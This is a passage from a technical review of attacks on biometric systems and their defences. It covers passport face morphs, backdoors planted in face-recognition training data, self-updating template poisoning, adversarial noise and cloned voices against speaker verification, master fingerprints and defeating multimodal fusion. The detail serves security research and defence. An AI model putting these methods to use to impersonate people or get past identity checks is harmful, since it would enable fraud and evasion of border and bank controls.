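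The connection with impersonation is unusually clear in *DINOFAS*, where the attacker in effect impersonates a generic live person. The spoof score is the distance between an image's features and the reference point for live faces, after scaling both to length one, so lowering the score is the same as raising the cosine similarity between them. Training aims to keep live faces within a distance of 0.5 (a similarity of at least 0.875) and spoofs beyond 1.6 (a similarity below −0.28). Ibrahim and colleagues tested the detector on existing collections of spoofs, none of which were designed to defeat it, so the error rates give no evidence about images designed to defeat it.

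A pattern optimised against a spoof detector survives injection better than printing, because the pixel values reach the detector nearly intact, although video compression may still damage a faint pattern. Depth and infrared sensors make the attack harder, since the attacker must falsify their data as well. Attackers also rarely have access to a commercial detector, so they would have to optimise the pattern on another model and rely on it transferring. AT3D, the printed surface from the previous section, got past commercial spoof checks by resembling skin, not through a pattern optimised against them.

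None of the tests described above requires a laboratory to try a gradient-based perturbation. NIST photographed physical objects and excluded injection, so it did not test altered pixel values. One of its six undisclosed attack types could be an optimised accessory, but the results contain no evidence of this. The Homeland Security programme names photographs, displays, masks and, since September, deepfakes as attack types.

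The ISO/IEC draft comes closest. It defines a modified sample as any alteration an attacker makes to impersonate someone or hide their own features, which would include an adversarial example. But its main table of examples lists deepfakes and synthetic voices, and the laboratory chooses which attacks to try. The scoring system would not rule out an adversarial example as too difficult. If an expert needed up to 25 days to develop a transfer attack and less than a day to repeat it, using public information and ordinary equipment, the draft's tables would give 11 points for developing the attack and 7 for repeating it, before any points for human supervision. A total of 18 is rated only basic, so a successful attack would count against a system tested at the substantial level.

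### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name. It requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the protection must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use poisoned training data or "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article specifies no test and no maximum success rate for attacks, so much will depend on technical standards and on what regulators accept as appropriate.

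The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, now apply from 2 December 2027, as summarised in *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

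Annex III covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera network that searches passers-by for people on a watch list. It excludes systems whose sole purpose is to verify that a person is who they claim to be. A bank's selfie check therefore usually falls outside this part of Annex III, even though remote checks like this are the main target of injection attacks.

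## Attacks on enrolment and training data

An attacker can also corrupt the system in advance, through either the enrolment record it will compare him with or the data used to train its network. He then shows his own live face to a genuine camera, so checks for spoofs and injected video do not detect the attack.

### Two people on one passport

Some passport offices let applicants supply their own photographs. An accomplice with a clean record can apply with a morph, a single image that blends his face with a wanted person's. The office issues a genuine passport in the accomplice's name, and the wanted person travels on it. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, trace the idea to a 2014 paper called *The Magic Passport*. They write that nobody knows how common morphs are, and that traditional border and immigration checks revealed the known cases.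 They cite examples from Slovenia and a 2018 news report about activists who got a photomontage into a passport.

In the older way of making a morph, software finds the same landmarks in both faces, warps the faces until the landmarks coincide, and averages the pixels. This can leave traces around the irises, nostrils and lips, but retouching the picture, or printing and scanning it, may remove them. Newer methods convert each photograph into a list of numbers from which an image generator can rebuild it, average the two lists, and generate a face from the result. These lists are different from the templates that a matcher compares, although an attacker could also average two templates and build a face from the result with the inversion methods described earlier.

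The geometry of templates explains why both people match. If the templates of two strangers are at right angles, the point halfway between them is 45 degrees from each, which is a cosine similarity of 0.71. The threshold used in earlier examples was 0.34. More generally, if the two people have a similarity of s, the midpoint's similarity to each of them is

√((1 + s)/2).

*Face Morphing with Diffusion Models* describes the same condition as an overlap between two people's acceptance regions. To reject a perfect midpoint between strangers, an operator would have to raise the threshold above 0.71, which would probably turn away many genuine travellers. Even an equal blend of eight templates at right angles to one another would have a similarity of 0.35 to each. Real morphs don't land exactly on the midpoint, and an officer may also look at the photograph. Ngan and Grother consider a blend of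 two people of the same sex and similar age and race much harder for a human to notice than a blend of a man and a woman. They consider a blend of twins or same-sex siblings harder still.

Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* describes a 2026 talk by Mei Ngan of NIST. Over seven years, leading developers' matching algorithms had come to wrongly reject far fewer genuine users, but had become little, if any, less vulnerable to morphs. NIST hopes algorithms that can tell twins apart will also reject morphs.

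### Detecting a morph with and without a second photo

A passport office that receives a new application may have only the suspect photograph. A single-image detector checks it for traces of blending, and its accuracy depends heavily on whether it was trained on morphs made with the same software. NIST reported in August 2025 that the best detectors caught up to 100% of morphs from software represented in their training data, with false alarms on 1% of genuine photographs. Detection could fall well below 40% on morphs from unfamiliar software.

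*Media Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports an average equal error rate of 3.58% for a single-image detector built on ArcFace. The equal error rate is measured at the threshold where the detector misses morphs and flags genuine photographs at the same rate. NIST's results suggest caution about such a figure unless the test morphs came from software the detector had never seen.

At a border gate, the system also has a live picture of the traveller. A differential detector compares the two pictures, usually with the help of a face recognition network, and looks for signs that the passport photograph contains a second person. NIST put the best of these detectors at 72% to 90% across different kinds of morphing software. In the 2026 talk, Ngan said one leading algorithm detected about 72% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%. If 10 of 100,000 travellers carried a morph, that detector would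 catch about seven of them and flag about 1,000 innocent people. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background for now and investigating flagged cases afterwards. NIST's *FATE MORPH* page, updated in January 2026, compares detectors at a stricter rate of three false alarms per 1,000 genuine photographs.

The simplest differential methods feed the difference between the two templates to a classifier. Demorphing instead tries to subtract the live person from the passport photograph and checks whether someone else remains. Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki (2026), in *Face Re-morphing*, do the opposite and blend the live picture into the passport photograph once more. If D is the passport photograph, L the live picture and R the new blend, their score is

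Δs = s(L, R) − s(L, D).

For a morph halfway between two strangers, s(L, D) is 0.71. If the new blend lands halfway between the morph and the live picture, s(L, R) is 0.92 and the score is 0.21. For a genuine pair with a similarity of 0.90, the score is only 0.07. But the score is also 0.21 for a genuine traveller whose face has aged enough to lower the similarity to 0.71. If every blend landed exactly on the midpoint, the score would add no information to the original similarity.

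Jin and colleagues argue that real blends behave differently, because a network tends to recognise a blend of two photographs of one person as that person, regardless of how similar the two photographs are. They report that the score separates morphs from genuine photographs across several morphing methods and networks. One of their two collections has only 102 genuine pairs, so a single false alarm changes its false-alarm rate by about one percentage point.

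A general-purpose AI model can also compare the two pictures. In *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, Ramachandra and Li (2026) gave this task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, without retraining it. They generated 50 versions of the instructions and chose the one that worked best on a separate group of ten people. With these instructions, the model missed 19% of morphs, compared with 70% for instructions written by hand, and raised no false alarms. The error rates imply that the test contained 120 morphs and 40 genuine pairs, and 40 pairs are too few to distinguish a false alarm rate of zero from one of several percent. All 23 missed morphs were made with the older landmark method, so the good results on generated morphs did not carry over to it.

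Passport offices with a database of earlier applicants can search it for faces that match the submitted photograph. A genuine renewal should return the applicant's old pictures with very high scores. A morph returns them with lower scores, and may also return pictures of the other person in the morph. NIST tested this in 2022 with one photograph of each person on file. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best classifier caught 92% of morphs when both people were in the database and 77% when only the applicant was.

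Ngan and Grother regard prevention as one of the most effective defences. An official can take the photograph, or a secure booth can send it straight to the issuing office. Fingerprints collected in person offer a second check, because an applicant has less opportunity to manipulate them. If neither is available, a border officer can take a new high-quality picture of a flagged traveller. A strong match between the two live pictures and an unusually weak match to a recent passport photograph suggest a morph. Injury or plastic surgery can produce the same result, as can ageing if the passport is old.

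### Backdoors in the training data

A morph affects one record, while an attack on the training data can affect every system that uses the resulting network. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds doctored images to the data so that the network learns to respond to a trigger, such as a particular pair of glasses. Without the trigger, the network works normally.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor with very few images. Their attacker knew neither the network nor the rest of its training data, which contained about 600,000 images. He added about 50 images (0.008% of the data) that contained the trigger and labelled them with the name of the person he wanted to impersonate. The trained network then recognised more than 90% of trigger images as that person. Another version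 used a single picture as the key and needed only five poisoned images (0.0008%), but it worked only for inputs very similar to that picture. A member of the team that collects the data could easily add that many images.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because the test photographs don't contain the trigger. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), 500 poisoned images in a training set covering 1,595 people made a network assign 99.19% of images containing the trigger to the target. Its accuracy on clean images was still 98.34%.

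These networks choose among the people in their training data. Most deployed systems are open-set, which means they also handle people outside that data, so an attacker has no name to attach the trigger to. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) found in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that the older attacks perform poorly in this setting. They made backdoors work by changing the loss function, which requires control of the training.

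Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, showed that poisoning the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. The network learns to place everyone who wears the trigger in the same small region of the embedding sphere. An insider then enrols while wearing the trigger, and anyone who wears it later matches the insider's record. The attack therefore needs an insider at enrolment as well as access to the training data.

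Le Roux and colleagues also tested whole systems, with 20 combinations of networks and 15 attack scenarios, and found that one poisoned network can compromise the rest. Besides the network that computes the templates, an attacker can poison the spoof detector so that it accepts any spoof carrying the trigger, or the face detector so that it misplaces the landmarks and the next network receives a misaligned face. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) likewise reports that a spoof detector can learn a backdoor with little loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, though some detectors were more vulnerable than others.

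How realistic poisoning is depends on where the developer gets its data. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) argues that an attacker usually doesn't know which system they will face and can't alter its training data. It favours an attack called FIBA, which works without poisoning. The insider enrols wearing a specially optimised mask, and others later wear the same mask. Le Roux and colleagues reply, in effect, that developers often buy data, training or ready-made networks, any of which an attacker could corrupt. An attacker with a specific target would probably find FIBA easier, while someone who poisons a popular public dataset could affect many systems without choosing them beforehand.

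Defenders can look for the poisoned images or for the trigger. To find the images, they compare the network's internal responses to all pictures labelled as one person and examine any group that stands apart. To find the trigger, they search for the smallest pattern that makes the network recognise every face as one particular person, and repeat this for each identity. An identity that needs a much smaller pattern than the others may have a backdoor. This search works best for small, artificial triggers and can miss a pair of glasses or a style of make-up, so *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* looks for triggers that someone could wear. The search is harder still in an open-set network, which has no fixed list of identities to test.

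Defenders can also remove neurons that seem to serve only the trigger, or retrain the network on clean data. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) criticises such repairs as reactive and computationally demanding for large systems. It proposes using a vision-language model to spot triggers in images and adding noise to neutralise them. Supervised enrolment is a cheaper precaution against attacks that need an insider. Staff can ask people to remove glasses and masks, although they might not notice subtle make-up.

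### Templates that update themselves

Faces change with age, so some systems update the stored template after a successful match. They may average the new sample into the old template or add it to a set of stored samples. Either way, an attacker who gets one sample accepted can influence what the system accepts later.

Suppose the system moves the stored template a tenth of the way towards every accepted sample and accepts any sample within 70 degrees of the stored template. The attacker's template is 90 degrees away, so the system rejects his face. He then presents an altered face whose template is 60 degrees from the stored one, in the direction of his own. The system accepts it and moves the stored template by 6 degrees. After four such steps, his own template is 66 degrees away and the system accepts his unaltered face. The stored template has moved only 24 degrees, so the owner still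 gets in and notices nothing. Logins by the owner pull the template back, so the attack works best on rarely used accounts.

Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic tested this kind of attack on face recognition in *Biometric Backdoors* (2020). An attacker who knew the network succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten injected samples. The rate was about 15% when the attacker had to develop the samples on his own network and rely on them transferring to the target. The researchers also proposed detecting attacks by checking whether successive updates push the template in the same direction, since ordinary changes in lighting or expression push it in various directions. The detector's equal error rate was 7% to 14%, partly because some genuine changes, such as a new beard, also have a consistent direction. An operator can instead refuse updates that are too far from the original enrolment,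 but the system will then adapt less well to ageing.

### Photo cloaks

People can also poison data to protect themselves. A photo cloak is a faint alteration that someone makes to their own pictures before posting them. If a company scrapes the pictures and uses them to build a record of that person, the record contains the wrong template, so a later, unaltered photograph should not match it.

Shan and colleagues released Fawkes, the best-known cloak, in 2020. It alters a photograph so that its template moves towards a different person's, while limiting the visible change. They reported that it prevented recognition over 95% of the time, falling to about 80% when the company also had some unaltered pictures, and that it always succeeded against the commercial services of the time. LowKey, which Cherepanova and colleagues published in 2021, instead moves the template away from its original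 position and optimises the change on several networks at once. It reduced the accuracy of Amazon's and Microsoft's services to below 1%.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues challenged both in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). The user has to choose a cloak before posting a picture and cannot change it once a company has scraped a copy, but the company can process that copy again with every new network. The researchers showed that a company could wait for a newer network that the old cloaks did not fool, or use the public cloaking tool to make its own training examples and teach a network to ignore the alterations. An improved cloak protects only the pictures that people post after its release.

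This argument holds even if cloaks work at first. A cloak could still protect someone from a company that never updates its network, but the user cannot know whether the company updates it. Older uploads and pictures posted by friends weaken the protection further. Wei and colleagues (2026) judge digital methods of hiding identity more vulnerable to re-identification than wearable disguises or special camera hardware.

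### When altered photographs undo anonymisation

More recent evidence on how such alterations affect current types of network comes from the related problem of de-identification. De-identification software replaces the faces in a picture with artificial ones, so that researchers can use the expressions and poses without knowing who the people are. Some programs compute a template of the real face, then choose a false identity at a safe distance from it. If an altered photograph gives the wrong template, the program measures the distance from that template instead of the correct one, and the artificial face may resemble the real person.

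In *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026) tested this on FIVA, a program that uses ArcFace. They altered photographs, replaced the faces and used six recognition networks to check whether the result still matched the original person. The table shows the average share that matched.

| How the attacker made the alteration | Matches at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 | Matches at an FMR of 1 in 100,000 |
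|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 0.2% | 0% |
| On FaceNet | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| On ElasticFace, the most effective substitute | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| On ArcFace itself (white-box) | 20.1% | 7.3% |

The leak is small at strict thresholds, and the practical threat is narrower than one would expect from the percentages, because anyone who can edit the original photograph can usually see the face already. The attack would matter more if someone could cause the same error without editing the photograph, for example with a worn pattern. Rosberg and colleagues leave that possibility to future work.

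One defence, retraining ArcFace on altered images, reduced the white-box rate at an FMR of 1 in 100,000 from 7.3% to 2.5%. But it also raised the share of unaltered photographs that leaked at an FMR of 1 in 1,000 from 0.2% to 5.9%, as measured by MagFace, one of the six networks. A second defence slightly blurred the image before ArcFace processed it. Combined with the retraining, this brought leaks from the three substitutes tested to almost zero at the strictest threshold. The blur does not affect the finished picture, because the software uses the blurred copy only to compute the template.

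Both results are discouraging for photo cloaks, though Rosberg and colleagues did not test any. Alterations made on FaceNet, an older network trained differently, had little effect on a system built around ArcFace, and a company that scrapes photographs can blur them as easily as de-identification software can. A cloak or an attack on FIVA might do better if it were designed to survive blurring, but the researchers did not test the blur against an attacker who knew about it.

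## Voice, fingerprints, iris and whole-body matching

Neural networks also turn speech, fingerprints, irises and whole-body images into templates, so an attacker can often reuse the methods developed for faces. The main difference is the sensor. A microphone picks up the room along with the speaker, the fingerprint reader on a phone covers only part of a finger, iris cameras work in infrared light, and a street camera captures more clothing than face.

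### Faint noise in speech

Speaker recognition systems usually compare templates by cosine similarity, as face systems do. Banks use them to verify callers. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bank of Ireland's system handles about 11,000 calls a day. Digital speech typically has 16,000 values per second, so a four-second clip gives an attacker 64,000 values to change, about 1.7 times as many as a typical face image.

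In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) used projected gradient descent to create noise that made one person's speech match another's on four open speaker models. They limited the noise to 1% of the maximum amplitude. With full access to the model, the attack succeeded every time. Noise made using one model fooled another in 11% to 78% of cases, and noise made using three models fooled the fourth in 67% to 89%.

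They then played the clips through three loudspeakers and recorded them on three phones. The table shows the success rates for two of the models. For the last column, they designed the noise using a network trained to predict how a clip will sound after playback and recording. The network serves the same purpose as the simulated camera angles used to design patterned glasses.

| Noise made on | Model attacked | Digital file | After playback | After playback, with simulator |
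|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA | ECAPA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RawNet | RawNet | 100% | 33.5% | 66.9% |
| Three other models | ECAPA | 70.3% | 57.8% | 75.8% |
| Three other models | RawNet | 88.9% | 79.5% | 80.8% |

RawNet learns its features directly from the sound wave, while the other three models start from a standard summary of the wave's frequencies, modelled on human hearing. Wang, Lei and colleagues think playback disturbs the raw wave more than the summary. That would explain why, after playback, noise made using the other models worked better against RawNet than noise made using RawNet itself.

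Kamel and colleagues are much more doubtful about such attacks. They rate the physical robustness of adversarial noise as very low, because background sounds, echoes and tiny timing errors disrupt it. The disagreement is probably partly about volume, since they consider changes below 0.2% of the maximum amplitude, a fifth of the limit in the playback tests. Those tests were also done in a soundproof studio, with the phone 30 centimetres from the loudspeaker. They show that adversarial noise can still work after passing through a loudspeaker and a microphone, but provide little evidence about an ordinary room.

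They also did not include a telephone line. A traditional line compresses the sound and removes any part of the pattern outside a range of about 300 to 3,400 hertz. However, a caller can avoid the loudspeaker and the room by feeding sound into the call from a computer. He would still have to rely on noise made on his own models.

### Cloned voices and the detectors that look for them

An attacker can use a cloned voice without knowing anything about the speaker model. Given a few seconds of the victim's voice, a speech generator produces new sentences that sound like the victim. The speaker model gives them a high score because they closely resemble the victim's real voice, just as a face matcher accepts a good photograph. A human listener would also hear the victim, whereas adversarial noise leaves the attacker's own voice audible.

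Cloned speech also survives playback better, because it reproduces the resonances of the victim's vocal tract instead of relying on a faint pattern. However, speech generators leave traces that a spoof detector can learn to recognise. According to Kamel and colleagues, detectors often rely on traces above 8,000 hertz, which telephone compression discards. A telephone line can therefore make a cloned voice harder to detect, although it hinders attacks that use faint noise. Kamel and colleagues also cite press reports of security audits in which cloned voices got past banks' live systems, but banks rarely publish the results needed to calculate a success rate.

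Researchers compare spoof detectors in a series of public challenges called ASVspoof. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) reports that detectors in the 2021 round worked well on speech transmitted by telephone, but were less reliable when the test moved from simulated rooms to real ones. The latest round used speech from almost 2,000 people, recorded on their own equipment, and included adversarial attacks for the first time. Seven of its 16 test attacks targeted the spoof detector, the speaker model or both. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the 53 teams did well overall, but that performance fell under adversarial attacks and on speech compressed by a neural network.

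One of the simplest attacks on a spoof detector passes every fake through the same short filter. If xₜ is the sound at moment t, the filtered sound is

yₜ = xₜ + Σ vₖ xₜ₋ₖ,

where the attacker chooses the weights vₖ so that the detector accepts as many fakes as possible. The filter works like the equaliser on a stereo, making some frequencies louder and others quieter. A detector cannot simply reject filtered speech, because every room and microphone filters sound as well.

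Alavi (2026), in *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters*, tested an audio filter designed to fool a standard detector to which the attacker had full access. The filter raised the equal error rate from 0.5% to 14.0% on a laboratory collection and from 11.0% to 37.2% on real-world recordings. Alavi set no limit on how audible the filter could be, so a human listener might notice it. Training the detector on filters designed to fool it gave an error rate of 28.7% under attack on the real-world recordings, compared with 36.7% for training on random filters. Training on the designed filters also raised the error rate on unfiltered real-world speech by about two percentage points. Alavi also got about the same robustness from the standard detector by using fakes from unfamiliar speech generators to decide when to stop training.

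Synthetic speech made to fool one detector can also fool others. *FoeGlass* (2026) describes a method for generating such speech. In almost all cases, this speech fooled other detectors more often than ordinary synthetic speech did. Detectors trained on the ASVspoof 5 data resisted fakes from one speech generator better than other detectors did, because their training data included samples from that generator.

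Detectors of adversarial noise also perform worse on unfamiliar recordings. Wang, Lei and colleagues built a detector with an equal error rate of 11.2%. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of genuine clips from audiobooks, but 19.9% of those from YouTube, which have more background noise.

### Master prints on small sensors

Most fingerprint systems look for minutiae, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. The traditional template is a list of these points, each with a position and a direction, and two prints match if enough points line up. A full fingerprint has many minutiae, but a phone's reader covers only a small part of the finger, which is less distinctive.

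People also place a finger slightly differently each time, so the phone stores several partial prints of each finger and unlocks if the new print matches any of them. With n fingers and k partial prints of each, an impostor gets n × k chances per touch. For one finger with 12 stored prints and an FMR of 1 in 1,000 per comparison, a random stranger's print passes up to 1.2% of the time.

A master print is a partial fingerprint that matches many people, usually defined as more than 4% of the users in a database (*A Novel Approach for Partial Fingerprint Identification to Mitigate MasterPrint Generation*, 2019). The earliest artificial master prints were only lists of minutiae. In *DeepMasterPrints* (2017), Bontrager, Roy and colleagues produced complete images, which an attacker could in principle turn into a false fingertip. They found these prints with an evolutionary search over the inputs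 of an image generator, the method other researchers later used for master faces.

Bontrager and colleagues tested the generated prints on 360 people whose prints had not been used in the search, with 12 partial prints for each person. On VeriFinger, the commercial matcher used in the search, one generated print matched 22.5% of them at a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 1,000. An ordinary print would be expected to match at most 1.2%. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the generated print matched 1.1%, or four people. Prints made for VeriFinger were less effective on other matchers. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, one matched 2.8% of people on an older open matcher and 3.6% on another commercial one. Bontrager and colleagues describe the print as about 30 times as effective as an average one on the older matcher, but they compare its success over 12 chances with the FMR for a single comparison. If an ordinary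 print also gets 12 chances, the generated print is only two or three times as effective.

*Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints* (2022) found that an attacker with several tries can do better with a set of prints that match different people. All these results come from digital images, so an attacker would still have to make a physical copy with the right ridges and get it past any spoof check before the phone asks for a code. The simplest remedies are larger sensors, fewer stored prints and stricter thresholds, though each makes the phone more expensive or less convenient.

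### Moving ridges instead of adding noise

Faint pixel noise has little effect on a matcher that relies on minutiae, the points where ridges end or split, because it doesn't move them. *AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023) therefore alters the ridges. It marks the minutiae in a fingerprint image and moves each one a fixed distance in a random direction, and a network then redraws the print to fit the new positions. A second network chooses points at which to warp the image, much as skin stretches when a finger presses and twists on a sensor. As in AdvFaces, a discriminator helps train both networks to produce realistic results.

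AdvBiom aims only at dodging and needs no access to a matcher. On 2,000 pairs of prints, with the false match rate set at 1 in 10,000, it cut the share that the commercial matcher Innovatrics correctly matched from 97.0% to 41.4%. Four pixel-noise attacks left that share at 93% to 96%. The researchers had made the noise using DeepPrint, a neural network matcher. The best noise attack cut DeepPrint's correct matches from 94.6% to 30.4%, while AdvBiom cut them to 46.4%. A matcher that learns from the texture of the whole image therefore seems to share face networks' weakness to pixel noise, while one based on minutiae largely avoids it.

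Deb and colleagues show that the altered images still look like fingerprints, with an average score of 0.86 out of 1 for resemblance to a fingerprint. But this score does not measure whether they still look like the same finger. Forensic examiners compare minutiae, as matchers do, so an examiner might also conclude that the altered print belongs to someone else. The attack also works on image files, and a person cannot rearrange the ridges on a finger before touching a sensor. Someone who wants to avoid recognition could use cruder methods, such as pressing the sensor unusually or making the skin wet or dry, which make prints harder to match.

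### Iris codes

Iris recognition is very accurate, and irises change little as people age. In a NIST test that searched 500,000 enrolled people, the best system missed 0.6% of those it should have found, as Jain, Deb and Engelsma report in *Biometrics* (2021). Iris cameras use infrared light, which shows the texture of even dark irises. John Daugman developed the classic method in the 1990s. Software finds the ring between the pupil and the white of the eye, unrolls it into a rectangle, and measures the local pattern of light and dark at many points. It keeps only the sign of each measurement, which gives a code of 2,048 zeros and ones.

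To compare two codes, the system calculates the share of bits that differ, called the Hamming distance. It leaves out bits that an eyelid or eyelash covers in either picture:

distance = differing visible bits ÷ all visible bits.

For example, the codes 10110100 and 10011100 differ in two of eight bits, a distance of 0.25. If an eyelid hid the last two bits, the distance would be 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. The system repeats the comparison for several small rotations, in case the person tilted their head, and keeps the lowest distance. Codes from two different eyes differ in about half their bits, and a typical threshold for a match is about one third.

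An impersonator who starts with 1,024 differing bits must therefore make about 340 of them match. The impersonator would begin with the bits whose measurements are close to zero, because their sign changes most easily. Some systems already ignore these bits because they also vary between genuine pictures of the same eye, which removes the easiest targets.

Gradient methods do not work directly on a binary iris code, because a small change to the image usually leaves every bit unchanged, so the gradient is zero. In 2019, Soleymani and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the code and computed gradients on the imitation instead. An attacker with full access to a newer system that uses a neural network throughout can compute the gradients directly. These attacks alter image files. To fool a real iris camera, an attacker needs something that changes the eye's appearance in infrared,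 such as a patterned contact lens. Ordinary cosmetic lenses can hide enough of the iris to prevent recognition, so someone who only wants to avoid being recognised may not need an optimised pattern.

### Matching people across cameras

Person re-identification uses a picture of someone from one camera to search for the same person in pictures from other cameras. A detector cuts out each person, a network computes a template of the whole body, and the system ranks the stored pictures (the gallery) by their similarity to the search picture. There is usually no enrolled record and no match threshold. Most tests exclude pictures of the person from the same camera as the search picture because they would be too easy to match.

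Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result shows the right person. Mean average precision also reflects how high the other correct pictures rank. For each correct picture, the tester calculates the share of results up to and including it that are correct, averages these shares for the search, then averages over all searches. If the correct pictures are in places 1, 3 and 6, the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average 0.72.

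Suppose an attack moves these pictures to positions 2, 4 and 7. Average precision falls to 0.48, and rank-1 accuracy for this search drops from 100% to zero. But an investigator who looks at the first ten results will still see all three pictures, so a large fall in rank-1 accuracy does not prove that the attack would hide anyone from a human operator.

The attack is also harder to design than one on face recognition. Someone evading face recognition usually has to avoid matching a clean enrolled photograph, but someone in patterned clothing may be wearing it in both the search picture and the gallery. A bold pattern could then make the person easier to follow, because it looks much the same on every camera. To prevent this, the pattern has to produce different templates on different cameras as the angle, distance, light, pose and folds in the fabric change.

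*advPattern* (2019) describes an optimised clothing pattern that cut rank-1 accuracy for finding the wearer from 87.9% to 27.1%. With an impersonation version, the system ranked the chosen victim first in 47.1% of searches. A fair comparison for dodging is a change of jacket, because many re-identification networks rely heavily on clothing. The pattern may add little for a dodger who can change clothes between cameras, but it would be more useful to an impersonator or a dodger who can't change.

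Gait recognition identifies people by how they walk and can work when their clothing changes. Many gait systems reduce each video frame to a silhouette, which discards the colours and textures that a printed pattern depends on. To fool these systems, the pattern would have to disrupt the step that separates the walker from the background. Wearing a long coat or deliberately changing stride is a more obvious way to evade them. Attacks that edit silhouettes directly require access to the data stream, so they are poor evidence of what someone walking past a camera could do.

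### How the modalities compare

| Modality | Access to the sensor | Room for hidden changes | Evidence on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | Easy, since anyone can call | Large: thousands of values per second, and listeners expect noise | Several models, re-recorded sound and public challenges, but little on live telephone systems |
| Fingerprint | The attacker must touch the reader | Small: the reader captures ridges, not colour | Good digital tests, with no physical trial of master prints or AdvBiom |
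| Iris | Close range, in infrared | Small, except on a contact lens | Mostly attacks on image files |
| Whole body | Easy, by walking past | Large, because clothing varies anyway | Few tests of worn patterns |

Voice is the most exposed of the four to impersonation, because an attacker can reach the system from anywhere and can use a cloned voice without knowing anything about the neural network. Whole-body matching is the easiest to evade, but few systems use it to grant access, so attackers gain less by impersonating someone.

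### What combining modalities gains

An operator can require two biometrics, such as a face and a voice. Suppose each has an FMR of 1 in 1,000 and rejects 2% of genuine users, and their errors are independent. If both must match, a zero-effort impostor passes once in a million attempts, but the system rejects about 4% of genuine users. If either is enough, the system rejects only 0.04% of genuine users, but the impostor passes once in 500 attempts.

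Suppose an attacker has a cloned voice that works 90% of the time. If the system accepts either a voice or a face match, he gets in 90% of the time, because the system is only as secure as the weaker check. If it requires both and he shows his own face, he succeeds about once in 1,100 attempts, with almost all of the protection coming from the face check.

Many systems instead combine the two scores into one, so a very good score on one biometric can make up for a bad score on the other. If the system accepts an average of 0.5 or higher, an attacker whose cloned voice scores 0.95 and whose own face scores 0.10 will pass with 0.525. Setting a minimum for each score prevents this, but it also locks out more genuine users, such as someone with a cold.

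The calculation for two required biometrics assumes that the attacker can defeat only one. A single video of the victim may supply both the face and the voice, and a live deepfake can present them together. A face and a fingerprint are harder to fake together, because the attacker needs separate material and has to fool two different sensors. Kamel and colleagues note that call centres often fall back on a PIN or security questions when voice recognition fails. An attacker can therefore fail the voice check on purpose and try those instead.

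Requiring every trait to match makes impersonation harder but dodging easier. India's Aadhaar identity system compares ten fingerprints, the face and both irises to stop people from enrolling twice, and had more than 1.3 billion people on file by 2021, according to Jain and colleagues. If a match on any one of these triggers an investigation, a person who wants a second identity has to alter them all. If every one had to match, the person could avoid an investigation by wearing a patterned contact lens.

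## Training models to resist attacks, cleaning inputs and detecting tampering

Combining several biometrics gives an attacker more to fake, but it does not make the individual networks harder to fool. Developers have therefore tried to make the networks more resistant to attack, and to clean or reject altered images. Many of these defences work well against attacks that don't account for them, but much less well against images designed to evade them.

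### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error on a set of photographs. Adversarial training instead reduces the error on the worst altered version of each photograph. If w stands for the weights, xᵢ for a training photograph, yᵢ for the person it shows and L for the loss, the goal is to

minimise over w the average over i of [ max L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

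In practice, training alternates between the two steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the change δ that most increases the error, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered photographs.

Researchers developed this method for classifiers with a fixed list of categories, but a face recognition system has to handle people who were not in its training data. In their RobFR tests, Yang and colleagues treated each person in the training data as a category and kept only the part of the network that computes templates. They relied on the resistance carrying over to new people. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, did without categories and trained on three photographs at a time: an anchor a, another photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of someone else. Their loss is

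L = max(0, s(a + δ, n) − s(a + δ, p) + μ),

where s is the similarity of two templates and μ is a safety margin. Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the unaltered anchor has a similarity of 0.70 to p and 0.20 to n. The loss is zero, so the network has nothing to correct. If an attack changes these similarities to 0.40 and 0.35, the loss rises to 0.15, and the training pushes the anchor's template back towards p. For n, the researchers chose the most similar stranger in the batch after altering the anchor, which makes the training harder and the network more robust.

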